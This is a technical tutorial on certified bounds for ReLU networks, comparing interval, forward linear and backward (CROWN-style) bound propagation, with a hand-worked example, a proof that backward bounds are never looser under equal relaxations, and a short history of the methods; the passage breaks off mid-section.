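# Combining forward and backward bound propagation for tighter neural network bounds

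## What a certified bound is, and how forward propagation computes one

Neural network verification is the part of formal methods that proves statements about a trained network for every input in a given region. The statement is most often robustness, which means that a classifier that labels a photograph correctly keeps the label when each pixel changes a little. Testing can cover only a finite sample of the altered photographs, so a verifier computes certified bounds, which are numbers that the network's outputs provably cannot cross for any input in the region.

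Verifiers that need less computation get their bounds by propagation. They go through the network layer by layer and compute, for each neuron, a set that contains every value the neuron can take. Propagation can run forward, from input to output, or backward, from output to input, and several methods combine the two. A forward pass is simple and yields bounds for every neuron, but it loses information about how neurons depend on one another. A backward pass recovers some of that information, but it first needs bounds on the hidden neurons, which a forward pass can supply.

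### The verification problem

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a feed-forward network as a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a weight matrix W and adds a bias vector b. Every layer except the last then applies an activation function, here the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), to each entry separately. A classifier outputs one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score.

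The margin is the score of the correct class minus that of another class. If the margin against every other class stays positive throughout the region, the label cannot change there. A classifier with ten classes therefore has nine margins to check. A verifier can fold the subtraction into the last weight matrix, which gives a slightly altered network whose only output is the margin. The problem then takes the form used in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which is to show that F(x) > 0 for all x in B. Here F is the altered network, and B is a box, which sets a lowest and a highest value for each input coordinate. For a photograph, B might hold every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some ε.

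The question is then whether the minimum of F over B is positive. Finding that minimum exactly is hard. If we fix whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative, the network becomes a linear function whose minimum is easy to find, but n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ such patterns. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) recounts that the paper introducing the verifier Reluplex proved robustness verification of ReLU networks NP-complete, by a reduction from 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. No known algorithm for such problems avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Approximating the minimum can also be hard. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that, for narrow networks applied repeatedly, approximating the worst-case output to within some fixed error is NP-hard. This setting is special, but the result shows that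 allowing a small error does not make the problem easy in general.

Complete verifiers settle the question if given enough time, which is exponential in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers, including plain bound propagation, compute in polynomial time a number L that is guaranteed to lie at or below the true minimum. Suppose the margin never falls below 0.4. A method that returns L = 0.1 has proved robustness. A bound of L = −3 is also valid, but it is equally compatible with a network that misclassifies half the region, so the verifier returns "unknown". *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (Le, Duong and colleagues, 2026) explains that incomplete verifiers can return this answer even when the property holds. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) calls the distance between a certified bound and the true extreme value the approximation error.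 The aim of combining passes is to shrink this error without too much extra computation.

Verification can continue after an "unknown" result. Li and colleagues describe a pipeline that starts with a gradient-based search for an input that violates the property. If the search fails, the tool runs one pass of bound propagation. It splits the box into smaller ones and bounds each only if that pass is inconclusive, so a tighter pass leaves fewer boxes to split.

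The word "provably" also assumes exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers round. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that, because of this rounding, verification with intervals or with the zonotopes described below is not sound in general for deployed networks. The derivations that follow are for the exact functions, without rounding.

### Interval bound propagation

The simplest forward pass, interval bound propagation (IBP), keeps two numbers for each neuron, a lowest and a highest value. Let the values that enter a layer lie between the vectors l and u. Split the weight matrix by sign into W⁺, which keeps the positive entries and has zeros elsewhere, and W⁻, which keeps the negative ones. Then

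lower bound of Wx + b = W⁺l + W⁻u + b

upper bound of Wx + b = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

The split is necessary because multiplying by a negative weight reverses the order of the bounds. For example, −2x is smallest where x is largest. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its output bounds are ReLU(l) and ReLU(u). Repeating the two steps up to the last layer gives an interval for the output and takes about as much computation as evaluating the network twice.

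That interval can be very wide. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) acknowledge that the IBP bound can be quite weak for general networks. They show that a suitable training procedure can adapt a network until the bound becomes tight, but this doesn't help someone who has to verify an existing network.

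Interval arithmetic gives loose bounds because of the dependency problem. For any x between −1 and 1, x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic computes [−1, 1] − [−1, 1] = [−2, 2] because it does not track that both intervals belong to the same x. Each operation is exact on its own, and the error comes entirely from combining them.

Networks are full of such repetitions, since every neuron feeds many neurons in the next layer and their paths meet again further on. Bollig has a small network with three hidden neurons that computes the larger of two inputs, by way of the identity

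max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂)

When both inputs range over [0, 1], so does the output. IBP correctly bounds the three hidden neurons by [0, 1], [0, 1] and [0, 0], but combining these bounds gives [0, 2] for the output. An output of 2 is impossible because it would require both x₁ − x₂ = 1, which forces x₂ = 0, and x₂ = 1. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that, in general, IBP admits combinations of neuron values that are individually feasible but that the network cannot produce together, and that its boxes grow more conservative with depth. How loose the bounds are depends on how the network represents the function as well as on the function itself. Albarghouthi's textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) remarks that one can always rewrite a network into another that defeats this kind of analysis.

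### The ReLU relaxation and forward linear propagation

A better forward pass has to track how each neuron's value depends on the network's input. Forward linear propagation does this by keeping a lower and an upper bound for each neuron, both linear functions of the input. Weighted sums of linear functions are also linear, so the only obstacle is the ReLU, which is not linear.

Suppose we know that the input z of a ReLU satisfies l ≤ z ≤ u. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU returns z, and if u ≤ 0, it returns 0. In both cases the ReLU is linear between l and u, and the neuron is called stable. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU has a kink between l and u, and the neuron is called unstable. Stability depends on the bounds as well as on the network, so a neuron whose input is never negative still counts as unstable if a loose method can only establish l = −1.

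For an unstable neuron the verifier encloses the graph between two straight lines, and this pair of lines is the relaxation:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). Since the graph bends upwards, it lies on or below that line, and no other line is a better upper bound over the whole range. The lower line, αz, runs through the origin. It is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1, because αz is then at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative. No single slope is best for all purposes. The area between the two lines is (u − l)(u − α(u + l))/2, which is smallest at α = 1 if u is greater than −l and at α = 0 if u is less than −l. Le and colleagues note that DeepPoly, a standard verifier that works backward, chooses its slope to minimize this area. The gap between the upper line and the true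 ReLU is widest at z = 0, where it equals −lu/(u − l). With l = −5 and u = 7, that is 35/12, or about 2.9. Narrower input bounds shrink the gap, so the quality of the bounds on hidden neurons, called intermediate bounds, affects everything computed from them.

The update rules follow. Let the vector a of neuron values satisfy

Px + p ≤ a ≤ Qx + q

for every input x in the region, with matrices P and Q and vectors p and q. The next layer computes Wa + b, and the same split by sign as in IBP gives

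(W⁺P + W⁻Q)x + W⁺p + W⁻q + b ≤ Wa + b ≤ (W⁺Q + W⁻P)x + W⁺q + W⁻p + b

To compute a lower function through a linear layer, the method uses the lower function of each input with a positive weight and the upper function of each input with a negative weight. At an unstable ReLU, it substitutes the upper function of z into the upper line and multiplies the lower function of z by α to get the new lower function. Neither line has a negative slope, so this step never needs to swap the upper and lower functions.

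At each ReLU the method also needs the numbers l and u, and in the end it needs a number for the output. Concretisation supplies them: it takes the minimum or maximum of a linear function over the input region. Over a box this requires no search. To minimise g·x + d, set each coordinate with a positive coefficient to its lowest value and each coordinate with a negative coefficient to its highest. If the box has centre c and extends by ε in every direction, the minimum is

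g·c − ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|) + d

and the maximum has a plus sign in place of the minus. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, who put forward and backward propagation into one framework for general networks, give the corresponding formula for regions of other shapes. For a ball in another norm, the dual norm replaces the sum of absolute values.

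Linear bound propagation handles x − x exactly, because the coefficients 1 and −1 add to 0 before concretisation. More generally, as Boetius and colleagues point out, it introduces no approximation error when every layer is linear. On the network that computes a maximum, it lowers the upper bound from 2 to 1.5. The upper line for ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and the other two neurons are stable and contribute x₂ exactly, so the sum is (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5 on the unit square. The remaining excess of 0.5 comes from the one unstable ReLU.

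Forward linear propagation treats repeated occurrences of a variable as independent once an unstable ReLU intervenes. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) says this of all bound propagation methods, including linear ones, which is too broad because in purely linear arithmetic x − x cancels to 0. As an example with a ReLU, let x lie in [−1, 1], let a = ReLU(x) feed two neurons v = a and w = a, and let the output be v − w, which is always 0. The forward pass stores the same two bounding functions for v and w, 0 below and (x + 1)/2 above. To bound v − w from above, it subtracts the lower function of w from the upper function of v, which gives (x + 1)/2 and therefore an upper bound of 1.

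Zonotopes, another forward method, avoid this error. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) defines a zonotope as the set of all points reached from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each by an independent amount between −1 and 1. These amounts are called error terms, and every neuron is a constant plus a weighted sum of the same error terms. Zonotopes represent linear layers exactly. Each unstable ReLU adds one new error term e for the gap in its relaxation, so in the example just given, a = x/2 + 1/4 + e/4. Because v and w contain the same e, their difference is exactly 0. The drawbacks are that the two lines around an unstable ReLU must be parallel, so the lower slope can no longer be chosen freely, and that the number of error terms grows with every unstable neuron.

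Most of what follows combines the forward pass with backward linear propagation, which starts from the output and rewrites it as a linear function of neurons in earlier and earlier layers. Like the forward pass, it ends with a linear function of the input, which is then concretised. It visits the layers in the same order as the backpropagation used in training, but it propagates the coefficients of linear bounds rather than derivatives. It also doesn't search for the inputs that produce a given output.

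### A worked example

Xu and colleagues illustrate their methods on a network small enough for hand calculation, and the same network will serve for the backward pass. It has two inputs, with x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 3], two hidden layers of two neurons each, and no biases:

h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = −3x₁ + 4x₂

a₁ = ReLU(h₁) and a₂ = ReLU(h₂)

z₁ = 4a₁ − 2a₂ and z₂ = 2a₁ + a₂

f = −2 ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

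We start with IBP. The lowest value of h₁ is 2·(−2) − 1 = −5 and the highest is 2·2 + 3 = 7. Because x₁ has a negative weight in h₂, the lower bound of h₂ uses the highest x₁ and the upper bound uses the lowest, which gives [−6 − 4, 6 + 12] = [−10, 18]. After the ReLUs, a₁ lies in [0, 7] and a₂ in [0, 18]. Next, z₁ lies in [4·0 − 2·18, 4·7 − 2·0] = [−36, 28] and z₂ in [0, 14 + 18] = [0, 32]. After the second pair of ReLUs, the lowest output is −2·28 + 0 = −56 and the highest is −2·0 + 32 = 32.

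For forward linear propagation, set all slopes α to 0. With this choice the result can never be looser than that of IBP, whereas a lower line with positive slope dips below zero on the left, where the ReLU itself never goes. Both neurons of the first hidden layer are unstable. Their lower functions are 0, and their upper lines, written out in terms of the input, are

a₁ ≤ 7(h₁ + 5)/12 = (7/6)x₁ + (7/12)x₂ + 35/12

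a₂ ≤ 18(h₂ + 10)/28 = −(27/14)x₁ + (18/7)x₂ + 45/7

The upper function of z₁ is 4 times the upper function of a₁, because the lower function of a₂ is 0 and contributes nothing. Its maximum over the box is 28. The lower function of z₁ is −2 times the upper function of a₂, and its minimum is −36. Neither bound is tighter than IBP's, because only one neuron contributes to each, and the maximum of that neuron's upper function equals the upper end of its interval.

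For the upper bound of z₂ both neurons contribute, and there the method gains. The interval bound of 32 needs a₁ = 7 and a₂ = 18 together; the former requires x₁ = 2 and the latter x₁ = −2. In the linear functions the two demands on x₁ meet as coefficients of opposite sign, 7/3 and −27/14, and nearly cancel:

z₂ ≤ (17/42)x₁ + (157/42)x₂ + 515/42

The maximum is 170/7 (about 24.29), at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3. The lower function of z₂ is 0, so z₂ is stable and its ReLU changes nothing. But z₁ is unstable, and its upper line is 28(z₁ + 36)/64 = (7/16)z₁ + 63/4.

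The last layer puts these together. The upper function of f is −2 times the lower function of ReLU(z₁), which is 0, plus the upper function of z₂, so the upper bound is again 170/7. The lower function of f is −2 times the upper function of ReLU(z₁), plus the lower function of z₂, which is 0:

f ≥ −(49/12)x₁ − (49/24)x₂ − 1001/24

The minimum of the right-hand side over the box, at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, is −56.

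How much of this is looseness? The network is small enough for an exact answer. Since a₁ and a₂ are never negative, neither is z₂, and ReLU(z₂) = z₂. The term −2 ReLU(z₁) is the smaller of 0 and −2z₁. Hence f is the smaller of z₂ and z₂ − 2z₁:

f = min(2a₁ + a₂, −6a₁ + 5a₂)

The signs of h₁ and h₂ leave four cases.

| Case | f as a function of the input | Lowest value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|
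| h₁ ≤ 0, h₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| h₁ ≤ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 | −3x₁ + 4x₂ | 0 | 18, at (−2, 3) |
| h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≤ 0 | −12x₁ − 6x₂ | −33, at (2, 3/2) | 0 |
| h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 | min(x₁ + 6x₂, −27x₁ + 14x₂) | −33, at (2, 3/2) | 132/7, at (6/7, 3) |

Two of the rows need an argument. In the third, h₂ ≤ 0 means x₂ ≤ 3x₁/4, so h₁ ≤ 11x₁/4 ≤ 11/2 and f = −6h₁ ≥ −33. In the fourth, x₁ + 6x₂ equals z₂ and cannot be negative, while x₂ ≥ 3x₁/4 gives −27x₁ + 14x₂ ≥ −33x₁/2 ≥ −33. To find the highest value, we use the fact that the smaller of two numbers never exceeds a weighted average of them. Weighting the two expressions by 27/28 and 1/28 removes x₁ and leaves 44x₂/7, which is at most 132/7. Both expressions equal 132/7 at (6/7, 3). The exact range of f is therefore [−33, 132/7], or about [−33, 18.86].

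| Quantity | IBP | Forward linear, slope 0 | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | [−36, 28] | [−36, 28] | [−36, 22] |
| z₂ | [0, 32] | [0, 24.29] | [0, 20] |
| f | [−56, 32] | [−56, 24.29] | [−33, 18.86] |

Forward linear propagation removes more than half of the excess at the upper end but none at the lower end, which is the end that matters for a margin. If the margin is the output plus 45, its true minimum is 12, so the classifier is robust on this box. Both forward methods give a lower bound of −11, so neither proves this.

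The cause is that the forward pass uses two different values for a₁ when it computes the lower bound. The neuron a₁ affects the output negatively through z₁ and positively through z₂. To make f small, the forward pass makes z₁ large by replacing a₁ with its upper line, and makes z₂ small by replacing a₁ with its lower line. At the input (2, 3), where the minimum falls, a₁ therefore counts as 7 in z₁ and as 0 in z₂. No single input can give a₁ two values, and the two lines agree only at h₁ = −5, where both are 0. The actual value of a₁ at (2, 3) is 7, so the term 2a₁ contributes 14 to z₂, but the forward lower bound counts this contribution as 0.

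## Running the backward pass, and why it is tighter

On the example network, the forward pass gives a₁ two different values. Backward linear propagation avoids this because it adds up everything a neuron contributes to the output before replacing the neuron with a line.

In the smallest case, a = ReLU(x) feeds v = a and w = a, and the output is v − w. The backward pass starts with a coefficient of 1 on v and −1 on w. Both neurons equal a, so the coefficient on a is 1 − 1 = 0, and a cancels before the pass replaces the ReLU with a linear bound. The lower and upper bounds on the output are both exactly 0, whereas the forward pass gave an upper bound of 1.

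### The steps of the pass

Suppose that the network has one output f, such as a margin folded into the last weight matrix, and that an earlier computation gave intermediate bounds l and u for every hidden ReLU. Computing a lower bound on f then takes five steps.

1. Write f = c·a + d, where the vector a holds the outputs of the last hidden layer, c is the last row of weights and d is the last bias. This is exact.
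2. Replace each neuron aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ) by a line in zⱼ. Use the lower line if the coefficient cⱼ is positive and the upper line if it is negative. Multiply cⱼ by the slope of the line to get the new coefficient gⱼ, and add cⱼ times the constant term of the line to d. The result is f ≥ g·z + d.
3. Substitute z = Wa′ + b, where a′ holds the outputs of the layer before. The coefficients on a′ are gW, and g·b goes into d. This is exact too.
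4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the coefficients stand on the network's input. Now f ≥ g·x + d for every x in the region.
5. Concretise g·x + d to get the lower bound.

For a ReLU, step 2 has four cases.

| Neuron | New coefficient gⱼ | Added to d |
|---|---|---|
| Stable, l ≥ 0 | cⱼ | 0 |
| Stable, u ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unstable, cⱼ ≥ 0 | αcⱼ | 0 |
| Unstable, cⱼ < 0 | cⱼu/(u − l) | −cⱼul/(u − l) |

The entry at the bottom right is negative, and its size is |cⱼ| times the widest gap between the upper line and the ReLU. When the lower line has slope 0, an unstable neuron with a positive coefficient adds nothing to d, and its coefficient becomes 0.

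Step 2 chooses the line by the coefficient's sign because a lower bound on −2a requires an upper bound on a, which the upper line provides. To bound f from above, the pass swaps the two lines. The lower and upper bounds therefore generally end with different coefficients, and the pass carries both sets. Li and colleagues say the running time is close to that of an ordinary gradient computation.

Steps 1 and 3 are identities, and step 2 replaces each term by something no larger, so the right-hand side stays at or below f throughout the region. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum et al., 2026) presents the same argument as a chain of two alternating inequalities, one in terms of the neurons' outputs and one in terms of their inputs, each of which implies the next. The argument requires only that the lines enclose the activation between l and u, regardless of how they were found.

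Zhong and colleagues use this fact in PANDA, a system that lets a network's owner prove to an outsider that the network is robust without revealing its weights. PANDA relies on a cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof, which adds a large overhead to every computation done inside the proof. The owner therefore searches for the lines outside the proof and shows inside it only that they are valid. Zhong and colleagues report that, for a network with 2.9 million parameters, generating the proof takes five minutes and checking it takes ten seconds. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) divide the work similarly in *TORCHLEAN*, which uses the proof assistant Lean 4. An outside verifier may produce the bounds, and Lean checks them against a formal definition of the network that also specifies whether the claim refers to real or finite-precision arithmetic.

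The five steps also work for activation functions other than ReLU. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the verifier CROWN, gives pairs of lines for tanh, sigmoid and arctan. These curves bend upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. So when the input range is entirely above zero, the straight line between the two ends of the curve lies below the curve, and any tangent lies above it. When the range contains zero, each line starts at one end of the curve and is tangent to the curve on the other side of zero, at a point found by binary search.

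### Where branches meet

In a network of plain layers, the matrix product in step 3 does the adding. Entry i of gW is the sum of gⱼWⱼᵢ over all the neurons j that neuron i feeds. Many networks also have connections that skip layers. A block of a residual network, for instance, returns its own input plus a correction:

r = a + V ReLU(Wa + b)

If the coefficients on r are c, the skip connection passes c to a unchanged. The other path passes cV through the activation step and then through W. The coefficients on a are the sum of the two results, and the pass must compute this sum before choosing a line for a.

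A block with one neuron shows what happens otherwise. Let y lie in [−3, 3], let a = ReLU(y), and let r = a − ½ReLU(a − 1). The true minimum of r is 0. Because the coefficient −½ is negative, a lower bound on r uses the upper line of ReLU(a − 1). Since a − 1 ranges over [−1, 2], that line is ⅔(a − 1) + ⅔ = ⅔a, so this path contributes −⅓a to the bound.

Adding the skip connection gives r ≥ a − ⅓a = ⅔a. The lower line of a with slope 0 then gives r ≥ 0, which is exact. If the pass instead chose a separate line for a as each contribution arrived, it would replace the term a with 0 and −⅓a with −⅓(y + 3)/2. The resulting bound is still valid, but it falls to −1 at y = 3.

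To get the order right on any network without loops, Xu and colleagues keep a running total of each node's coefficients and a count of the unprocessed nodes that it feeds and that the output depends on. After processing a node, the pass adds that node's contributions to the totals of the nodes that feed it and lowers their counts by one. A node joins the queue when its count reaches zero. Xu and colleagues prove that at the end only the network's inputs have coefficients left, and that these form a valid linear bound.

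The same procedure works for expressions that contain several networks. Li and colleagues use it on V(x) − V(f(x, π(x))), where π is a controller, f gives the next state of the controlled system, and V is a function whose value should fall at every time step. The state x appears in three places, and the pass adds the coefficients from all three before it concretises.

### The example network, from output to input

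The forward pass gives the intermediate bounds [−5, 7] for h₁, [−10, 18] for h₂, [−36, 28] for z₁ and [0, 170/7] for z₂. All slopes α are 0, as before. The backward pass then computes the lower bound on f as follows.

| Stage | Expression at or below f |
|---|---|
| Read off the last weights | −2 ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂) |
| Choose lines in the second hidden layer | −(7/8)z₁ + z₂ − 63/2 |
| Substitute z₁ and z₂ | −(3/2)a₁ + (11/4)a₂ − 63/2 |
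| Choose lines in the first hidden layer | −(7/8)h₁ − 287/8 |
| Substitute h₁ | −(7/4)x₁ − (7/8)x₂ − 287/8 |
| Concretise at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 3 | −42 |

The backward pass is tighter because of the third row, where the neuron a₁ receives −(7/8)·4 = −3.5 through z₁ and 1·2 = 2 through z₂. The pass adds these to get −1.5 before it chooses a line, so a₁ needs only its upper line. The neuron a₂ receives 1.75 and 1, which have the same sign and add up to 2.75, so it needs its lower line, which is 0.

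The lower bound rises from −56 to −42. If the margin is f + 45, its certified lower bound is 3. The backward pass therefore proves that the classifier is robust on this box, which neither forward method could do. The true minimum of f is −33, and the remaining gap of 9 comes from the relaxations and the intermediate bounds used to build them.

The upper bound stays at 170/7, or about 24.29. Because ReLU(z₁) has a coefficient of −2, the upper bound uses its lower line, which has slope 0 and is constantly 0. Everything that passes through z₁ therefore drops out, leaving f ≤ z₂ = 2a₁ + a₂. Both coefficients are positive, so both neurons take their upper lines, as in the forward pass. The bound doesn't tighten because cancellation needs two contributions of opposite sign, and the slope of 0 has removed one of them.

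### Why the backward bound is never looser

As the improvement on the lower bound illustrates, the backward pass never gives a looser bound than the forward pass when both use the same intermediate bounds and the same two lines for every neuron. The difference between the two bounds then has a simple formula.

For each hidden neuron i with output aᵢ, let Lᵢ(x) and Uᵢ(x) be the linear lower and upper bounds on aᵢ that the forward pass stores. Since both bounds are valid, Lᵢ(x) ≤ aᵢ ≤ Uᵢ(x) for every x in the region.

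The proof compares the two passes using mixtures of them. For each hidden layer k, the backward pass runs from the output to layer k and gives an inequality f ≥ Σcᵢaᵢ + d, where the aᵢ are that layer's outputs. The forward functions then replace each aᵢ, with Lᵢ used where cᵢ is positive and Uᵢ where it is negative. This gives a linear function of the input, Mₖ, that lies at or below f.

The forward and backward passes are the two ends of this family. If K is the last hidden layer, the backward part of M_K only reads off the last weights, so M_K is the lower function of the forward pass. In the first hidden layer, the stored functions are the two lines of each neuron applied to its input, which is an exact linear function of x. So M₁ is the function that the complete backward pass computes. It remains to show that each step from Mₖ to Mₖ₋₁ never lowers the function.

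For a neuron j in layer k with coefficient cⱼ, Mₖ and Mₖ₋₁ both use the same line, the lower one if cⱼ is positive and the upper one if it is negative. Both therefore have the same constants and the same coefficient gⱼ on the neuron's input zⱼ. They differ only in how they treat the sum zⱼ = ΣWⱼᵢaᵢ + bⱼ. In Mₖ, the forward pass has already bounded each term separately, using Lᵢ where gⱼWⱼᵢ is positive and Uᵢ where it is negative.

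For a neuron i in layer k − 1, let pᵢ be the sum of all positive products gⱼWⱼᵢ, taken over the neurons j that it feeds, and let nᵢ be the sum of the sizes of the negative ones. Neuron i then contributes to Mₖ the amount

pᵢLᵢ − nᵢUᵢ

In Mₖ₋₁ the backward pass has added the products first, so the neuron has the single coefficient pᵢ − nᵢ and contributes

(pᵢ − nᵢ)Lᵢ if pᵢ ≥ nᵢ, and −(nᵢ − pᵢ)Uᵢ if pᵢ < nᵢ

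Subtracting the first expression from the second leaves nᵢ(Uᵢ − Lᵢ) when pᵢ ≥ nᵢ and pᵢ(Uᵢ − Lᵢ) when pᵢ < nᵢ. In both cases the factor is the smaller of the two weights, so

Mₖ₋₁(x) − Mₖ(x) = Σ min(pᵢ, nᵢ)(Uᵢ(x) − Lᵢ(x))

with the sum over the neurons of layer k − 1. No term is negative anywhere in the region, because Uᵢ never lies below Lᵢ there. By induction from the last hidden layer down to the first, M₁ ≥ M_K throughout the region, and the total gain is the sum of these expressions over all hidden layers but the last. For upper bounds, apply the argument to −f.

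The last hidden layer is missing from the sum because each of its neurons has only one weight into the single output, so nothing can cancel. The two passes therefore agree when there is only one hidden layer. For example, the backward pass also gives 1.5 on the network that computes the larger of two inputs.

On the example network, only the first hidden layer can contribute. For a₁ the weights are p = 2 and n = 3.5, and for a₂ they are p = 2.75 and n = 0, so the gain is 2(U₁ − L₁). With L₁ = 0 and the upper function from the forward pass, this is

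2U₁ = (7/3)x₁ + (7/6)x₂ + 35/6

which is exactly the difference between the backward function −(7/4)x₁ − (7/8)x₂ − 287/8 and the forward function −(49/12)x₁ − (49/24)x₂ − 1001/24. At (2, 3), U₁ equals 7 and the gain is 14, the distance from −56 to −42.

The formula gives the gain at each input, but a verifier reports minima, and the two passes may reach their minima at different inputs. The improvement in the reported minimum is at least the gain where the backward function is smallest and at most the gain where the forward function is smallest. In the example, both minima are at (2, 3), so the improvement is exactly 14. The inequality holds at every point, so the comparison doesn't depend on the region being a box.

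The same algebra supports the early papers' advice to fold the subtraction of two class scores into the last weight matrix. Zhang and colleagues recommend this, as does *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). If a verifier instead bounded the two scores separately and subtracted the upper bound of one from the lower bound of the other, each neuron in the last hidden layer would feed two outputs, and the verifier would combine its two contributions only after replacing each with a number.

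### What the comparison leaves open

This proof applies only when the two methods use equal relaxations. It doesn't show which method is tighter if they choose their slopes by different rules or use different intermediate bounds, even if one runs backward and the other forward. Full backward propagation, for example, computes its own bounds for the hidden neurons, so switching to it changes the lines as well as the direction of the pass.

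With slope 0, forward linear propagation is never looser than IBP, and the backward pass is never looser than forward linear propagation, so the backward pass is never looser than IBP. With other slopes, forward linear propagation can be looser than IBP, so this argument no longer applies.

The proof also concerns forward passes that store just two functions per neuron. What produces the gain is adding before bounding, and a forward pass can do this too if it stores enough. Zonotopes are an example. Suppose both lines around an unstable neuron have the slope s = u/(u − l), and let t = −ul/(u − l) be the vertical distance between them. The zonotope then represents the neuron as

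a = sz + t/2 + (t/2)e

with a new error term e between −1 and 1. If the contributions of a to the output add up to a coefficient c, then e has the coefficient ct/2, and the constant and the error term together contribute at least ct/2 − |c|t/2. This is 0 when c is positive and ct when c is negative, which is just what a backward pass with the same two lines adds to d. On a box, with the same intermediate bounds, the two methods therefore return the same number.

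### Where the method came from

The backward pass has at least two origins, linear programming and direct reasoning about lines. Wong and Kolter (2017) developed the linear programming version in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* because they wanted a bound fast enough to compute during training. They replaced each unstable ReLU with three linear inequalities, a ≥ 0, a ≥ z and the upper line. Minimising the margin under these constraints is a linear program, and its minimum is a certified bound. But solving one program for every image and every competing class would take too long.

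Every linear program that minimises has a dual, a maximisation program whose value at any feasible point is at most the minimum of the original. Wong and Kolter show that the dual of their program has the form of a network that runs from output to input and is almost identical to the backpropagation network. It has one free variable between 0 and 1 for each unstable neuron. Any setting of these variables therefore gives a certified bound in a single backward pass, without a linear programming solver.

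Their free variable is the slope α, and their dual variables are the coefficients of the backward pass with the sign reversed. The two methods agree on the example network, whose box has centre (0, 1) and extends by 2 in each direction. With all slopes at 0, the dual objective is the sum of −0.875 from the linear part at the centre, −2(1.75 + 0.875) = −5.25 from the extent of the box, −31.5 from the relaxation of z₁ and −4.375 from that of h₁. The total is again −42. The dual view also shows, more clearly than the step-by-step derivation, that with fixed intermediate bounds no choice of slopes can raise the backward bound above the minimum of the linear program. Wong and Kolter set each slope to u/(u − l), the slope of the upper line, instead of searching for the best slopes.

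Weng and colleagues derived their algorithm, Fast-Lin, directly from the two lines, also using the slope u/(u − l) for both. They note that it bounds each layer the same way as Wong and Kolter's method, although the justifications are quite different. Equal slopes simplify the pass because the slope used at an activation no longer depends on the coefficient's sign. The lower and upper bounds then have the same coefficients and differ only in their constants.

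Weng and colleagues tested the tightness of these bounds by comparing them with exact results from Reluplex. They measured the largest change per pixel for which each method could certify that the label stays the same. On a small handwritten-digit classifier with two layers of 20 neurons, Fast-Lin certified 0.0309 on average over 100 images, while the smallest change that altered the label was 0.0777. With three layers, the numbers were 0.0229 and 0.0682. Fast-Lin thus certified between a third and two fifths of that smallest change, but ran more than 10,000 times faster than Reluplex.

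In CROWN, Zhang and colleagues dropped the requirement that the two lines be parallel. They let the lower line have any slope between 0 and 1, which makes Fast-Lin a special case, and chose the slope that minimises the area between the lines. On a seven-layer network for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, the average certified change per pixel rose 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169, while the time per image rose from about 9 to 17 seconds. On a four-layer network for handwritten digits, the certified change rose 21%. Fast-Lin and CROWN both run backward, so these figures measure the benefit of a free slope, not of the backward direction.

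*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) puts the linear-programming and direct approaches into one framework. In it, all these methods bound the relaxed problem greedily, one layer at a time, with one lower and one upper line per neuron. The paper groups Fast-Lin with the zonotope verifier DeepZ and the verifier Neurify because all three use parallel lines. CROWN and DeepPoly, a verifier from 2019, do not have that restriction, and Salman and colleagues attribute their better results to the free slope. Xu and colleagues likewise describe CROWN and DeepPoly as the tightest of the efficient methods that relax each neuron by itself.

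## When the gain is large, small or negative

When both methods use the same relaxations, the backward pass improves on forward linear propagation by the sum of min(p, n)(U − L) over all hidden neurons except those in the last hidden layer. Here p and n are the sizes of a neuron's positive and negative contributions, and U − L is the gap between its two stored linear functions. The backward pass can give looser bounds than IBP or a pass with other slopes.

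### Conditions for a gain

A neuron adds to the gain only if it reaches the output along paths of opposite sign and its gap is nonzero. The formula takes the smaller of p and n, so the gain depends on how balanced they are as well as how large. A neuron with p = 5 and n = 5 contributes five times its gap, while one with p = 9.5 and n = 0.5 contributes only half its gap, although p + n is 10 in both cases. In a wide layer with random weights, p and n are nearly equal for most neurons.

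Gaps arise at unstable neurons and are widest where the input range extends far to both sides of zero. A stable neuron creates no new gap, but gaps carry over to it from the neurons that feed it, so it can contribute too. Depth increases the gain because every hidden layer except the last adds its own sum. The largest gains should therefore come from networks with several layers, many unstable neurons and weights of mixed sign.

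The gain is zero in three situations, and in each of them IBP can still be looser than both linear passes.

With one hidden layer, the sum has no terms. On the network that computes the larger of two inputs, both linear passes give an upper bound of 1.5, while IBP gives 2.

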